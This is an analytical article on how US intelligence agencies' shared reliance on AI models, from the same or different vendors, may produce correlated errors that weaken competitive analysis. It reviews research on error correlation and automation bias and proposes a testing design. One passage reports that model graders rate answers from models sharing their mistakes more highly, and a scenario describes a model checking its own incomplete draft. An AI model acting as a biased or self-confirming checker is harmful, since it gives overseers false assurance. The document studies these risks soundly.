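NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It gave the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the heads of other agencies with intelligence offices 120 days to change their procurement so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors.

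The memorandum also encourages agencies to use the same systems. Within the same 120 days, the Director, the Secretaries of War and Energy and the head of the NSA were to start joint exchanges of data and models for tasks common to several agencies. These exchanges should work across "enclaves", the separate secure networks on which agencies keep their data. Under another provision, agencies should be able to use models that others customise or build, where possible.

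Sharing saves money, and a small agency that could afford only one model might get a choice of several. But a model that one agency has fine-tuned on its past reports would spread that agency's habits to every agency that adopts it. The effect of the exchanges depends on whether they distribute many models or mostly the same one.

Both deadlines fell on 3 October. By early December there appeared to be no public account of what the agencies had done to meet them. A classified annex was due a month earlier, so some of the instructions may never become public. The agencies' own directive on AI, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, is out of date. It was meant to advance a Biden memorandum of October 2024, but NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance.

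*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 5 October that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would also take on the White House's AI portfolio. He is responsible for joint assessments and shares responsibility for the model exchanges, so he is well placed to ask whether the exchanges are making the agencies' judgements less independent.

The US Congress had already encouraged reuse in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), part of the annual defence act that became law on 18 December 2025. The section gives the intelligence community's chief information officer a year to identify commonly used AI systems that other agencies could adopt with little modification. Each agency's chief AI officer must then adopt a policy that promotes sharing their components, including models and their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The policy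 covers both models that agencies bought and those they built, as far as sharing is practical and protects intelligence sources.

The section also calls for model contract terms that encourage competition and make it easier to combine different companies' products. Agency heads must track how well their AI performs on eight counts, which include efficacy, safety and fairness but not whether it makes the same mistakes as another agency's AI.

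The list of reusable systems, due on 18 December 2026, could save an assessor a good deal of work because it should show which systems are already common and which are likely to spread.

The intelligence authorization bills for fiscal 2027 don't require agencies to check whether they depend on the same model. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its version by 14 votes to 3 in May, according to *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. The committee's summary of the bill, in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), lists 11 sections on AI, none of which requires such a check.

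Some provisions would still help an assessor. The bill would order a review of how agencies label intelligence that AI has generated or modified, and would require the Director to tell Congress about novel uses of AI before agencies deploy them. It would also write Directive 203, the analytic standards, into law. Reliable labels would let the assessor find the passages that came from a model, but he or she would also need to know which model.

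The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own version on 20 July. That bill would create a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). ExecutiveGov reports that it would also significantly increase funding for access to frontier models, the most capable available. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December.

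### How the NSA lost a model

The government has good reason to want several suppliers, as its dispute with Anthropic shows. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "any lawful use" of its models, but the company would not lift its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products.

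The Pentagon had made two designations under different laws, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one of them, along with the order to end all government use. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). The Pentagon reaffirmed it in early June (Miller, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, 2026), and the dispute was still going on in late August.

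The NSA kept using Anthropic's technology. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised this as a way around the chip shortage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Switching to OpenAI would have been difficult then because OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA. NSPM-11 later required agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but it allows waivers of up to a year. Breaking Defense noted that these waivers could cover Mythos.

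In a separate decision in June, the administration imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security, and the company had to withdraw both. Two people told Defense One that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). One of them thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions.

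The administration let about 100 organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The whole interruption lasted about three weeks, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

NSA staff could have continued at least some of this work if a second supplier's model had already been approved and installed. This protection is limited because one government can restrict several companies at once. In the same week that the administration eased its controls on Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models after talks with officials.

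### Why several suppliers may not mean several views

Ellis and NSPM-11 present a choice of vendors as a way to keep AI available, whereas Pfaff wanted multiple models so that the tools would not all lead to the same answer. Contracts with several vendors do not ensure what Pfaff wanted, because they don't determine which model an analyst uses for a particular question.

A good plan for interruptions can reduce the variety of models that agencies use. Suppose that the CIA uses a model from OpenAI to assess a missile programme and the DIA uses one from Anthropic. If the DIA loses access to Anthropic's model and switches to its backup from OpenAI, both agencies will rely on the same developer. Nobody is likely to notice, because the DIA's work continues without a break.

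Agencies may also end up using the same model without any interruption. NSPM-11 directs them to acquire the most advanced models, and they will probably use similar test results to decide which those are. Each could sensibly pick the highest-scoring model, and they would then all have the same one.

Some arithmetic shows that having the same models available to every agency does little by itself. Suppose three agencies can each choose from the same three models, and each uses one of them on a given question.

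| How the agencies choose | All three use the same model | At least two use the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Each picks at random | 11% | 78% |
| Each uses the same favourite 80% of the time and the others 10% each | 51% | 95% |
| Someone assigns each agency a different model | 0% | 0% |

Even if the agencies chose at random, at least two of them would use the same model on more than three-quarters of questions. If one model were the clear favourite, all three would use the same one about half the time. These figures don't measure how often the agencies would make the same errors, and an analyst may consult more than one model or ignore them all.

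An assessor should therefore record how many approved models each agency could switch to within a day, which measures its protection against interruption. The assessor should also record, for each key judgement, how many different models the agencies used to form their separate views. In the second row of the table, each agency has two backups, yet all three agencies' views rely on the same model for about half of all questions.

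## Measuring whether different models make the same mistakes

Giving each agency a model from a different developer makes the agencies' judgements more independent only if the models make different mistakes. Researchers have tested whether they do on hundreds of models, mostly with exam questions and public forecasting questions, because both have known answers. Models from different developers are often wrong on the same questions. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from the models and how much from the questions.

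### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

The simplest measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. It excludes correct answers because two good models will often agree simply by both knowing the answer. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so two models that picked among those at random would match a third of the time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a fixed set of questions. Questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard have four answer options, while most on the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, have ten.

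| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Average pair gives the same wrong answer | 60% | 42% |
| Rate if wrong choices were random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |

Their third dataset is a little closer to analysis because it required judgement. Twenty models from five companies rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, a total of 1,800 combinations. The researchers rated 450 of these themselves and counted the difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because if a researcher was too harsh on a résumé, every model will look too generous about it.

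Kim and colleagues also looked at which pairs of models agreed most on wrong answers. Sharing a developer raised agreement by 2 percentage points on Helm and nearly 7 on Hugging Face, where sharing an underlying design added almost 8 more. On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than the developer. When both models were one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) more accurate than average, agreement was 13 to 14 points higher on Helm and 5 points higher on Hugging Face.

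If every agency buys the most accurate model available, as NSPM-11 encourages, their models may make unusually similar errors, even if each comes from a different developer. The total number of shared errors could still fall. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on the same 15 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, or 7.5 per cent of all questions. Two strong models might both be wrong on only 5 per cent and give the same wrong answer on 70 per cent of those, or 3.5 per cent of all questions. An assessor needs to know the share of all questions on which the models give the same wrong answer, as well as how often their answers match when both are wrong.

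On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of these. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, which makes the result relevant to anyone compiling an inventory of models.

The same paper simulates a hiring process that resembles the sorting of intercepts. Up to 20 employers each picked a model at random to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have been rejected by all 20 employers. With the models, about 20 per cent were. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20 per cent is not an error rate. But the result suggests that a message ranked at the bottom by one agency's sorting tool could be ranked there by every agency's, even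 if the tools use different models.

### Allowing for accuracy

Another approach counts agreement across all questions and subtracts what the models' accuracy would produce anyway. If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent. They should therefore be right or wrong together on 82 per cent. The score is the excess over that figure as a share of the largest possible excess:

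similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models are actually both right or both wrong on 91 per cent of questions, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree as much as independent models would, and a negative score means they agree less.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this score in two ways. They counted two models as agreeing only when both chose the same answer, whereas the basic version also counts cases where the two chose different wrong answers. They also used the probability that each model gives to every option, because a simple count would record a disagreement between a model that is 51 per cent sure of an answer and one that is 49 per cent sure of it, although the two are nearly the same. For each question, they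 multiplied the two models' probabilities for each option and added up the results, then averaged these totals over all questions. To calculate the expected agreement, they assumed that each model spreads the probability it does not give to the correct answer evenly over the wrong options.

They applied the refined score to 130 models on two sets of exam questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same band, so that companies reusing their own work would not affect the result. Similarity rose with accuracy. The effect was stronger in models given extra training to follow instructions, a group that includes nearly every model an analyst would use.

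Both teams also tested models as checkers of other models' work, a job the CIA has in mind for its AI assistants. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One marked 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, and 67 per cent of those from a more accurate competitor. Kim and colleagues found that a checker tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. A second model from another developer is therefore a weaker check on a draft than it seems, unless someone has compared the two models' errors.

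### Forecasts, and the part that chance plays

Intelligence analysts usually give a likelihood instead of choosing an answer from a list. The error of a forecast is the probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70 per cent has an error of −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it does not. A researcher can then calculate the correlation between two models' errors on the same questions.

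*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how strongly the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were correlated on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. Spiro concluded that the three models amounted to "a single oracle with noise".

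The questions had been settled between 2019 and 2025, so the models could have learned some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were right and extremely confident, with a probability above 95 per cent or below 5 per cent. Without these, the average correlation was 0.78. The filter misses questions whose answers only one or two of the models had seen, and it also removes questions that all three got right through sound reasoning.

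A bigger problem with reading 0.77 as a measure of shared bias is that unbiased forecasters can also have correlated errors. Two forecasters might study ten elections separately and both correctly give the favourite a 70 per cent chance in each. If seven favourites win and three lose, both forecasters have an error of −0.3 in the same seven elections and +0.7 in the other three. Their errors have a correlation of exactly 1, although neither forecaster is biased, because the same ten outcomes determined both sets of errors.

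A forecast error therefore has two parts. One is misjudgement, the gap between the forecast and the best probability that anyone could have given on the evidence. The other is chance, the gap between that best probability and what happened, and it is the same for everyone who forecasts the question. If the misjudgements of two equally good forecasters are independent, then:

correlation of errors = chance ÷ (chance + misjudgement)

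Both quantities here are variances, which measure how widely the errors spread.

Spiro's figures allow a rough estimate of how much chance contributed. The three models had average squared errors (Brier scores) between 0.16 and 0.18, while the combined forecast of the Metaculus community scored 0.084 on the same questions. The community's score includes its own misjudgements as well as chance, so chance can hardly account for more than 0.084, or about half of the models' error. That much chance would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.5, so the models must have shared something else to reach 0.77.

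The models' errors may have matched more because the models lacked the same information than because they shared a bias. The models were given only the title and background of each question, while the community of human forecasters could follow the news. A perfect forecaster given only that information would also have done worse than the community, and two such forecasters would have made matching errors.

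All three models overestimated how often events would happen, which is better evidence of a shared bias: Claude by 7 percentage points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini by 14. Chance errors should mostly cancel out over 568 questions, so overestimates this large are unlikely to be due to luck. Access to current news might have corrected part of the bias, though.

Spiro compares 0.77 with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among members of human crowds. How much chance contributes depends on the questions, so the comparison would be much more informative if people had individually answered the same 568 questions with the same information.

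### Hard questions or shared blind spots

Kim, Goel and their colleagues compared models with a baseline in which all questions are equally hard. Suppose instead that half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that two models are each wrong on 5 per cent of the easy questions and 45 per cent of the hard ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent within each half. Each model is wrong on 25 per cent of all questions, so a baseline that uses only accuracy predicts that both will be wrong on 6.25 per cent. They will actually both be wrong on 10.25 per cent, because their errors fall mostly on the hard questions.

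Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters on the same two leaderboards, with slightly more models. Nikhil Garg also worked on the Kim paper, so he was partly re-examining his own result. The researchers applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, and uses them to predict how likely the model is to answer correctly. They subtracted these predictions from the models' actual results, then checked whether the differences were still correlated across models.

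The correlations were strongly positive when the baseline ignored question difficulty, much as the earlier papers had found. They shrank substantially once the baseline accounted for difficulty, and some became slightly negative. This suggests that most of the excess agreement arose because some questions were harder than others.

Their second experiment makes that conclusion much less secure. They started with only OpenAI's models on Helm. These models probably share much of their design and training data, but the method showed almost no correlation among them. As they added models from other companies and repeated the calculation, a correlation among the OpenAI models appeared. They saw the same effect in 57 simpler programs that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests looked related only when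 Jo and colleagues included other kinds of program in the comparison.

This happens because the method has to estimate how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If all the models have the same blind spot, they all miss the same questions, and the method classes those questions as hard. It takes a model without the blind spot to show that the questions were answerable. An agency that tests only the three models it has bought could therefore find no excess agreement precisely because the three are so alike.

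Jo and colleagues could not determine whether Helm's models err roughly independently once difficulty is taken into account, or are too similar for anyone to tell. But they concluded that some monoculture exists among the Hugging Face models, because these fell into two groups that matched who had built them and how, not any speciality such as mathematics.

They also proved that a sufficiently complicated baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. A researcher who chooses the baseline afterwards can therefore get almost any result, so the reason for the choice must be written down beforehand.

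For intelligence work, the main issue is how to define a "hard" question. In the first experiment, Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so a wrong answer that most models choose counts as part of the question's difficulty. An intelligence assessor may consider that answer the shared error. Suppose every model accepts a forged document as genuine. If experienced analysts are also fooled, the forgery is good, and changing models may not help. But if most analysts spot it, the models share a blind spot. The models' answers alone can't distinguish these cases, so a useful test must also include people.

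A customer who receives three matching wrong judgements is equally misled whatever the cause. The number of joint errors measures that risk. The choice of baseline matters when choosing a remedy, because buying a different model will not help much if the evidence itself is misleading.

### Newer models and more realistic questions

These studies tested models that are now old, and their exam questions weren't written to resemble intelligence work. More recent tests fill some of the gaps.

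Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. Each model answered every question five times. For each pair of models, they calculated a baseline for shared wrong answers. They used the pair's overall error rates to predict how often both would be wrong, and the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. Shared wrong answers exceeded this baseline by around 0.14, on a scale where 1 is the largest excess possible. Overall error rates don't fully account for the difficulty of each question, so some of the 0.14 could be the effect that Jo and colleagues described.

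They also tried to predict which pairs of models would share errors by comparing the models' answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts. Similarity in wording, measured by how well a file-compression program could exploit patterns common to both models' answers, was a better predictor than similarity in meaning, which was no use. The pairs with the least similar wording had about half the excess of the most similar ones. An official who finds that two models' reports make different points has therefore learned little about whether the models make different errors.

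Some recent studies of forecasting measure whether models give similar forecasts, but models can do so without making similar errors. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models predicted the results of 104 football matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94. The models may have shared misconceptions about football, or they may just have all recognised the stronger team. Averaging the seven forecasts barely improved on a typical single model.

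In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues gave five models 113 questions about real events that were settled after the models' training data ended. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made very similar forecasts, although they come from two American companies and one Chinese company. Grok 4 and a model specially trained in forecasting differed more. A developer's name or nationality is therefore a poor guide to which models' forecasts will differ.

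Correlations between forecast errors will also become harder to interpret as models improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute had to extrapolate because the human forecasts dated from 2024. Better forecasters misjudge less, so chance accounts for a larger share of their errors. By the formula above, the errors of two excellent forecasters would have a correlation close to 1 even if the forecasters were completely independent.

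The way researchers define an error can change the result considerably. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.68 between separate runs of the same model, which is lower than the 0.77 Spiro found between different models. But it scored each answer as right or wrong, whereas Spiro used probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show that two copies of one model are more independent than models from two developers.

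Corrections can also raise the estimate of how similar models' errors are. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put factual questions about 300 writing systems to four families of models. The families' error rates matched more closely after a correction for how common each feature was, with average correlations above 0.9.

A few studies use questions like those an intelligence agency faces. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested models on the first days of the Middle East conflict that began in late February 2026, after the models' training had ended. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave the models only news published up to each one, and asked 42 questions with checkable answers. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals among many parties. They tended at first to expect that the conflict would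 soon be contained, and later moved towards expecting a long one. The early expectation looks like an assumption the models shared, but many human commentators may have made it too, and the study did not measure shared errors.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini played out nuclear crises against each other and predicted their opponents' next moves. GPT-5.2 consistently underestimated aggression. On the game's escalation scale, Gemini's predictions were off by an average of 149 points and Claude's by 85. This suggests some real differences between the models, but they faced different opponents and situations, so their errors are not directly comparable.

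*Before the Action* (2026) comes closest to an analyst's daily work. It tested 15 models on 988 cases and scored the quality of the hypotheses they proposed. The models sometimes used techniques from intelligence training, such as the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which an analyst weighs each piece of evidence against every explanation. A researcher could also use the same answers to count how often all 15 models missed the right explanation, which would be more useful to an assessor than a ranking of the models.

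No published study appears to have measured shared errors on intelligence-like tasks using recent models, a baseline for difficulty and a human comparison group. An agency would have to do this itself, and it has classified cases and experienced analysts that outside researchers lack.

### A test an agency could run

The questions should come from tasks in the inventory that feed joint assessments. A good set would combine old cases, whose answers the agency now knows, with new questions about events in the next few months. Classified cases are less likely to be in a commercial model's training data, but their outcomes may have become public, and if the agency has fine-tuned a model on its own reports, the training data may include the whole file. New questions avoid this problem. The organisers should freeze the evidence for each one at a fixed date, as Li and colleagues did.

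The old cases must include some in which the usual interpretation was right, because a set of famous failures would exaggerate shared error. They must also include some in which it was wrong, because those are the cases competitive analysis is meant to catch. Some packets should contain a known trap, such as a fabricated source or several reports that all come from one person.

Most published measures need answers that someone can mark as the same or different. For summaries and hypotheses, the organisers can list beforehand the facts a good answer must contain and the mistakes an answer might make. Two people who don't know which model wrote which answer can then check the answers against that list. Using one of the tested models as the marker would bring back the favouritism that Goel and colleagues found.

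Each model should answer every question about five times, as in Tieman and Markou's study. The repeated runs show how often a model repeats its own errors, which gives an upper reference point for how often different models share errors. If models from two developers share errors nearly as often as two runs of the same model do, using the second developer's model adds very little variety.

The organisers should also run the test under two conditions. In the first, every model gets the same documents and prompt, so that any difference comes from the models. In the second, each agency uses its usual search index and prompts. If shared errors are much more common in the second condition, the agencies probably have a problem with their indexes or prompts, which new models won't fix.

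For the human comparison, about ten analysts from different agencies should answer the same questions from the same documents, without AI and without seeing the models' answers. Metaculus used a similar design in its spring 2026 tournament. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions given to 173 AI forecasting programs, and the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the programs. The professionals did only slightly better than a team of the best programs, and the difference could have been due to chance.

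The main requirement will be the analysts' time. If all ten spend half an hour on each of 300 questions, they will need 1,500 hours. Giving each question to only four of them reduces this to 600.

The organisers can use these answers to calculate three independence baselines. They should choose all three, and any difficulty bands, before they see the results.

| Baseline | How to calculate the expected joint errors | What an excess would suggest |
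|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | Multiply the two models' overall error rates | The models are wrong together, for whatever reason |
| Difficulty for other models | Sort questions into bands by how many models in a large, varied pool missed them, then multiply the error rates within each band | These two models are more alike than models in general |
| Difficulty for analysts | Do the same with bands based on the analysts' answers | The models share blind spots that people lack |

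In the earlier example of easy and hard questions, the first baseline was 6.25 per cent, and the baseline that accounted for difficulty was 10.25 per cent. If both models were wrong on the same 14 per cent of questions, the excess would be 7.75 points over the first baseline and 3.75 over the second. The pool of models used to calculate the second baseline should include some that no agency plans to buy, because if the pool contains only similar models, the mistakes they share can make questions look harder than they are.

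The organisers should then make the same calculation for pairs of analysts from different agencies. If two models share many more errors than two analysts do, replacing the analysts' separate first readings with the models' would make the agencies less independent. If the analysts share as many errors as the models, the errors more likely come from the evidence or from common training, as they did with Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories.

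Forecasts need separate treatment because a sound forecast can still miss by chance. The simplest check is to take all the questions on which two models both gave about 70 per cent and count how often the event happened. If it happened only half the time, both models were overconfident on those questions. Another method is to measure how far each model's forecast was from the analysts' average and correlate those gaps, without using the outcome. The organisers should compare one model with the average of half the analysts and the other model with the average of the rest. Otherwise any error in a single human average would appear in both gaps and make them correlate even if the models' errors were unrelated.

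How many questions the test needs depends on how much shared error it has to detect. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 per cent of questions, so that independent errors would coincide on 4 per cent. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a real excess, the approximate numbers are:

| Both models are actually wrong on | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 11% (about half of errors shared) | 85 |
| 8% | 235 |
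| 6% | 850 |

These are minimum figures, because the baseline is itself an estimate and questions about the same crisis are not independent. Forty questions about one week of one war may provide only as much information as a handful of independent ones. The questions must also be hard enough to produce mistakes, because a model that is wrong 5 per cent of the time makes only five errors in 100 questions, which is too few to compare. Tieman and Markou left out any pair of models that had fewer than 30 questions on which at least one was wrong, and an agency could adopt the same rule.

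A set of about 300 questions would be a reasonable start. It would detect a large overlap in errors but probably miss a small one. It would be too small to give reliable results for individual topics, so a finding such as "the models fail together on Chinese politics" should prompt more testing on that topic before anyone changes a contract.

The report should give the joint error rate and how far it exceeds each baseline, with margins of error, and list the exact model versions, prompts and dates. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting how much the evidence overlapped as well as how varied the models were. The organisers should also list every question that all the models got wrong and describe what misled them. An experienced analyst may learn more from twenty such cases than from a correlation. Because the results apply only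 to the versions tested, the agency should keep part of the question set secret and repeat the test whenever a supplier replaces its model.

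## Tracing how a model's error reaches analysts, and keeping some judgements apart

Models that make the same mistakes harm competitive analysis only if analysts adopt those mistakes. Suppose two agencies use the same model, which is wrong on 10 per cent of questions, and each agency's staff independently catch 40 per cent of its errors. Each agency then issues a wrong judgement on 6 per cent of questions, and both are wrong together on 3.6 per cent (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6). If they used two models with the same error rate but independent errors, both would be wrong together on only 0.36 per cent. But if staff caught 90 per cent of the errors, both would be wrong together on only 0.1 per cent, even with the shared model. The harm therefore depends heavily on how often staff catch a model's errors, and on whether staff in different agencies miss the same ones.

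### One missing report

Suppose a country moves bridging equipment to a river on its border and announces an exercise. Two agencies receive the same 40 reports and have to judge whether the country is about to invade its neighbour. In one report, a clerk at a regional blood bank mentions that the army has ordered a large delivery of fresh blood for next week. Blood keeps for only a few weeks, so an army has little reason to order so much for an exercise.

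The agencies use assistants from different contractors, but both run on the same model. At the first agency, an analyst asks for a summary of the reporting on troop movements. The summary covers 12 reports and leaves out the blood order, which doesn't mention troops. An analyst at the second agency asks whether the exercise could be cover for an attack. Her summary covers 14 reports but also leaves out the blood order, which the model classed as routine medical supply.

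Both analysts then ask the model for hypotheses and get similar lists, with an annual exercise at the top, an attempt to frighten the neighbour in the middle and an invasion at the bottom. Under "invasion", the model writes that there is no reporting of medical preparations, so the missing report now counts as evidence against an attack.

The model drafts a key judgement that an invasion is "unlikely", and cites the lack of medical preparations as a reason. It then checks the draft against the analytic standards. The draft passes because it uses an approved term for likelihood, considers alternatives and gives a source for each claim. The model cannot detect that a report is missing, because it compares the draft with its own summary. The CIA's planned assistants are also meant to both draft and check.

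At the coordination meeting, the analysts discover that they reached the same conclusion and that both noticed the lack of medical preparations. They had never discussed the question, so each becomes more confident.

An assessor who wants to trace such an error afterwards will need records from well before the final draft.

| Step | Records to keep | Sign that the error got through |
|---|---|---|
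| Summary | All the reports the model received, and those it used | An important report is missing from the summary |
| Hypotheses | The model's list and the analyst's final list | The analyst changed nothing |
| Key judgement | The model's draft and the published text | The likelihood and main reasons are the same |
| Check | The comments, and the material available to the checker | The checker had only the summary |

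An unchanged draft does not prove that the analyst accepted it blindly, because they may have had good reasons to agree. The clearest evidence of blind acceptance is a claim left in the draft that the analyst would have corrected after reading the original reports, such as the one about medical preparations.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to miss something because the system did not flag it. The analysts in the example made the second mistake when they missed the blood order, but most experiments test only for the first.

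*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, then received advice that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst. They changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people rely on it more. But some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake.

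Future officers did better in the same experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. After allowing for differences in skill at the task and knowledge of AI, the cadets had an estimated 8 per cent chance of following the AI's advice when it was wrong, compared with 18 per cent for the public. Military training may explain the gap, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had more experience of AI's mistakes.

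The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested, but it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible, but it means official approval of a model could make analysts less likely to question it.

Doctors are a useful comparison because they also interpret incomplete evidence. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received correct ones, so the course had not fully protected them.

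Radiologists did much worse in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven of them rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced radiologists, and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones.

The radiologists may have followed wrong advice more often than the cadets because they had more reason to trust it and found it harder to check. The first ten suggestions they received were all correct. The cadets had to give an answer before seeing the advice, and they could compare the aircraft with a guide. Intelligence analysts are probably more like the radiologists, since a good model will usually be right and they can rarely verify a judgement about a foreign government's plans right away.

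Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment closest to an analyst's job in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*. They gave 29 German soldiers, all students on an intelligence course, 50 news articles about the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. Fourteen had an AI tool that searched, summarised and labelled the articles, and the other 15 had an ordinary keyword search. After 30 minutes, the soldiers with AI had given better answers overall, and their probability estimates were closer to those of seven experienced analysts. The tool helped most with short factual questions and made no significant difference on questions that needed an argument.

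The tool also failed on both trick questions. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed, and the tool gave an answer other than the correct one, "none". The experiment measured how useful the tool was, not how often soldiers copied its mistakes. It also treated the experts' views as correct, so it could not show what happens when they are wrong.

A tool that always offers an answer may also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people answered "I don't know" 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent of the time with it. When money was at stake, the figure with advice rose only to 7 per cent, although people became more willing to override the AI. This is a serious concern for intelligence, where "the evidence is inadequate"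 can be the right judgement, as it was when the State Department's analysts assessed Iraq's nuclear programme.

### Whether AI makes people's work more alike

Several controlled experiments have found that people's work becomes more similar when they use a model. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Padmakumar and He found that essays by different people became less diverse when they wrote with a model. Doshi and Hauser found that a model's ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. Anderson and colleagues found the same convergence in brainstorming, even though each person felt more productive. An agency that looked only at its own reports would see that they had improved, but not that they had become more like other agencies' reports.

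A more uniform writing style does not in itself matter for competitive analysis, because intelligence agencies already impose a common style, and two reports can use the same words for probability and still disagree. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that writing style became more uniform after ChatGPT's launch, while the core meaning of texts survived AI editing. The increase in uniformity was smaller in news articles, possibly because editors restricted the use of AI.

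*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that the meaning of a text can change as well. The researchers asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Among those who relied heavily on a model, nearly 70 per cent more essays took no side. The participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

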